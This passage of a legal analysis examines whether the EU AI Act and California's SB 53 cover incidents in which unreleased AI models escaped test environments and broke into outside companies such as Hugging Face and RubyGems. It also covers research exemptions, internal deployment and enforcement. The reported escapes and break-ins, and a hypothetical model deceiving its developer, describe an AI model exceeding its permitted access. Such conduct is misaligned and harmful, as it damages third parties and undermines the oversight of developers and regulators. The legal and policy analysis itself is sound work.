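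The Act has more than one exclusion for research, though news reports on the incidents usually refer to a single exemption. Article 2(6) is probably the least useful to the companies, because it applies only if scientific research is the product's sole purpose, and a model meant to become a commercial chatbot also has a commercial purpose. Recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is outside the Act only until the product reaches the market or enters service. A company that checks whether its next model can hack is testing a product, so it would rely on Article 2(8) and the exception in Article 3(63).

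The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions", as its last sentence makes clear. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, for the system's intended purpose. Nobody planned these break-ins, so they were not real-world tests in that sense, even though the model reached a real company. This has the slightly odd result that a careful trial on a real network, with the owner's consent, could fall under the Act when an accidental break-in does not.

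### The lifecycle argument and the product argument

The European Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the main training stage that gives a model its general abilities, and ends when the company retires the model. The Commission had taken the same view in its 2025 guidelines, citing recital 114, which refers to measures along a model's entire lifecycle.

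Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around the two triggers. Gori added that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model its developer has not yet released. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers go further and say the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach. *Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, also describes the Act as product safety law and groups it with the AI laws of South Korea and Vietnam.

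Neither argument settles the matter by itself. The lifecycle argument is about how long the duties last for a model that the Act covers, but the Commission still has to show that the Act covers the model. The product argument leaves out how much of product law applies before a sale. A manufacturer has to design and test a product properly before selling it, and an inspector can later ask for the records.

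At least one duty in the Act clearly begins before release, which is to notify the Commission of a model that will exceed the compute threshold for systemic risk. That doesn't mean every other duty starts as early. The legislators may have wanted early notice only so that the Commission would be ready when the model came out.

### A model that the company never releases

Under Article 3(3), the provider of a general-purpose model is someone who develops it and places it on the market. If the company never places it on the market, the model has no provider, and the length of its lifecycle doesn't matter. This is the strongest argument for the lawyers who say the Act does not apply.

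But a company can use a model for years without releasing it, and this internal use may count as placing it on the market. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the most detailed analysis. It sets out four ways the Act could cover an AI system that only its maker uses. Pistillo raises some of the difficulties listed in the last column.

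| Route | Argument | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Putting into service | The definition includes a company's "own use in the Union" | A company that uses the system only outside the EU is not covered |
| Placing on the market | Supply can be free, and other EU rules count use in a company's own business as commercial | This stretches the ordinary meaning and leaves little difference between the two triggers |
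| Deployers in the EU | A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, which can include its maker | This brings in the duties of a deployer, which are lighter than a provider's |
| Output used in the EU | The Act covers foreign companies if people use the system's output in the EU, for example research results that the company sends to a European office | Somebody has to use the output, and a break-in at a European company is hardly a use |

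The first route fits the text best, but it works only for systems, because the Act does not list "putting into service" as a trigger for models. Under Recital 97, however, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model also counts as placed on the market. For example, if an American developer gives its engineers in Paris a coding agent that runs on an unreleased model, it has put the agent into service in the EU, so both the agent and the model would fall under the Act. The developer could presumably avoid this by not letting its European staff use the agent.

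The recital, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, makes an exception for models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential for a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. A developer might claim this exception for a coding agent, although the claim is weaker if the agent writes the software behind the developer's chatbot. But the recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission's answers to common questions, cites the recital and limits the exception to models without systemic risk. The leading developers therefore cannot use the exception for their most capable models. The 2025 guidelines are less clear. They give internal use that is essential for a product or affects people's rights in the EU as an example of placing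 on the market, but the example does not mention systemic risk.

Pistillo also argues that if internal general-purpose models were exempt along with the systems built on them, the Act would cover a company's internal use of narrow, weaker AI but not of its most capable models. That would be a strange result for a law based on risk. But the legislators used "putting into service" for "AI systems" and omitted it for "general-purpose AI models" in the same sentence. A court may well think they intended the difference, even though it has become awkward.

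Under all of these routes, testing a model does not by itself count as using it. A model that has only been evaluated has not been put into service, because nobody is using it for its intended purpose. Whether the Act covered OpenAI's internal research model therefore depends on what else OpenAI's staff did with it before the breach, and where they were at the time.

### What counts as scientific research

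Calling a model a "research model" does not exempt it from the Act, because Article 2(6) exempts only scientific research, a term the Act does not define. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which also distinguishes scientific research from product research. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research includes scaling up production.

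In AI, scientific research would include training a model with a deliberate fault to study that fault, or working out how a model performs its internal computations. Product research would include projects to use computer chips more efficiently in training, and most work in which a model helps to build its successor. Many safety researchers worry about using models this way because people might lose track of how the next model works.

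Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Particle physics is scientific at any scale, and EU data protection law counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. It can also be hard to tell scientific research from product development by purpose, since a discovery about how models learn may later be used in a product. A company could build a general-purpose model into a system designed only for science. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the system might be exempt even if the model inside it would not be.

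A model that reached outside companies was evidently not under full control, so one could argue that its developer did not meet the condition about control and was not doing scientific research in this sense. But under the European Chemicals Agency's guidance, conditions are controlled if measures are in place to limit exposure and risk. A developer with a serious but imperfect test environment might still meet that standard.

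### A model that the company releases later

A developer can use a model long before releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

Suppose a model breaks into an outside company's systems during a test in June, and its developer releases it in the EU in September. In June the exception in Article 3(63) appears to apply, so the model is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act. From September the Commission can say that the model's lifecycle began with its pre-training run, and that the duty to assess systemic risk already existed in June.

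This would make a duty in June depend on a decision in September. The developer could not know at the time whether it was breaking the law, and it could undo the breach by cancelling the release. A court would probably hesitate to uphold a large fine on that basis.

A more modest reading, which avoids the problem, is that the developer has to show when it releases the model that it has assessed and reduced the systemic risks. An assessment that ignored a break-in three months earlier would plainly be inadequate. The developer would then be liable for the poor assessment in September, not for the break-in itself. The Commission may want to go further. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, before any release.

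The modest reading is easier to defend in court, but it does little to help the company the model broke into. It also gives a developer with an embarrassing test result a reason to keep the model in-house and go on using it there, where the Act may not apply.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, makes the developers' position somewhat harder to defend. According to Pistillo, it requires them to assess risks during development, before a model reaches the market, and to continue only if those risks are acceptable. Signatories can hardly say that they never expected duties during testing. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act to a model that the Act does not cover.

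### An unreleased version of a model already on the market

The Commission's argument works best for an update. Under its guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is the same model, before and after release. If people in the EU already use the model, it is on the market even while the company tests an improved version. Article 2(8) and the exception in Article 3(63) apply only before a model is placed on the market, so they no longer exempt the company. The duty to assess systemic risk is continuous and covers the new version from its first day.

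A company could dispute the Commission's view of what a model is, since the Act does not define the term. If a model consists of its parameters and architecture, as Sun and colleagues propose, an update with new parameters is arguably a new model, and testing the update takes place before that new model's release. The Commission seems to have the better argument, because recital 114 would mean very little if each round of fine-tuning started a new lifecycle.

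The guidelines are less helpful when the next model comes from a new pre-training run. That model is legally new, even if its name and behaviour are similar to the previous model's, and its status depends on whether the company ever releases it. Two unreleased models could therefore take part in the same test and break into the same server, while the Act covers only the one from the older pre-training run. Outsiders seldom know which run a model came from, so the Commission would have to ask the company.

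The Hugging Face breach may have been a case like this. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI had a duty to keep assessing Sol's systemic risk, including during tests. The research model had the larger confirmed role in the breach, but the Commission would need one of the arguments about internal use to apply the Act to it.

### The purchasing agent in its vendor's test laboratory

The vendor of the purchasing agent could have a similar accident on a smaller scale. Suppose it tests a new version in a simulated warehouse, and the agent sends orders to a real supplier. Article 2(8) probably excludes the test from the Act, because the new version has not yet been placed on the market or put into service.

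If the vendor also uses the new version to buy supplies for its own office in Lyon, however, it has put the system into service, and the Act applies even though no customer has seen the product. This makes little practical difference for an agent that only buys goods, since few duties follow. But if the vendor also let the agent plan its employees' shifts, it could have to meet all the high-risk duties once these apply.

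### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. A few days before the powers took effect, Stan put the size of the responsible unit at 36 people.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 recipients, according to an Agence Europe report cited by Soares. The requests covered security, independent external testing and monitoring after release. On 9 October, Commissioner Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, Constantin reports. The Commission separately pressed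 providers that had not published summaries of their training data.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc writes that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations. Neither account mentions a similar request to Google.

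Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company, and no court had ruled on whether the Act covers testing.

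The Commission's response to the RubyGems incident may be better evidence of its view than its public statements. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file an incident report that the Act required. If the Commission thinks a report was due, it must believe that the Act can apply to an accident during testing. That position is easy to defend if the models were versions of one already on the EU market, but much harder if OpenAI had never released them.

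Timing could also complicate enforcement, because the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 but the Commission could not impose fines for violating them until August 2026. OpenAI's models reached RubyGems in May 2026, and the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct from before August, although a failure to file a report arguably continues until the company files it.

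### Remedies for a model that is not for sale

Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, some of its powers are poorly suited to these incidents. It can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it, but these measures mean little for a model that nobody can buy. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. Yet he linked restrictions and recalls to models "placed on the EU market".

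Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a provider can say it has shut down the model and now uses another one. He would prefer the regulator to spell out what companies must do to prevent the next incident, possibly including limits on internet access until they have fixed the safety problems. Such requirements seem more useful than a recall, because a weak test environment endangers outsiders whichever model is running in it. But the AI Act attaches duties to models and systems, and a test environment is neither, so the Commission could require a better one only as a way of reducing a particular model's risk.

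Liability law may help the victims more directly, but it has a similar problem. Gori points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. If an AI model escaped from a test, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the company did not want the escape, or whether the company must show what it did to prevent it.

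### Internal use under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 avoids much of this dispute by explicitly covering internal use. Pistillo notes that large frontier developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. The law's duties also begin with training a frontier model, so they apply even if the developer keeps the model in-house.

The law still might not have required a report on incidents like those of 2026. A model that escaped and broke into another company's servers without deceiving anyone would not have caused a critical safety incident unless somebody was hurt. If the model also deceived its developer during a hacking test, the developer could not easily avoid reporting it by citing the law's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception, because a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking.
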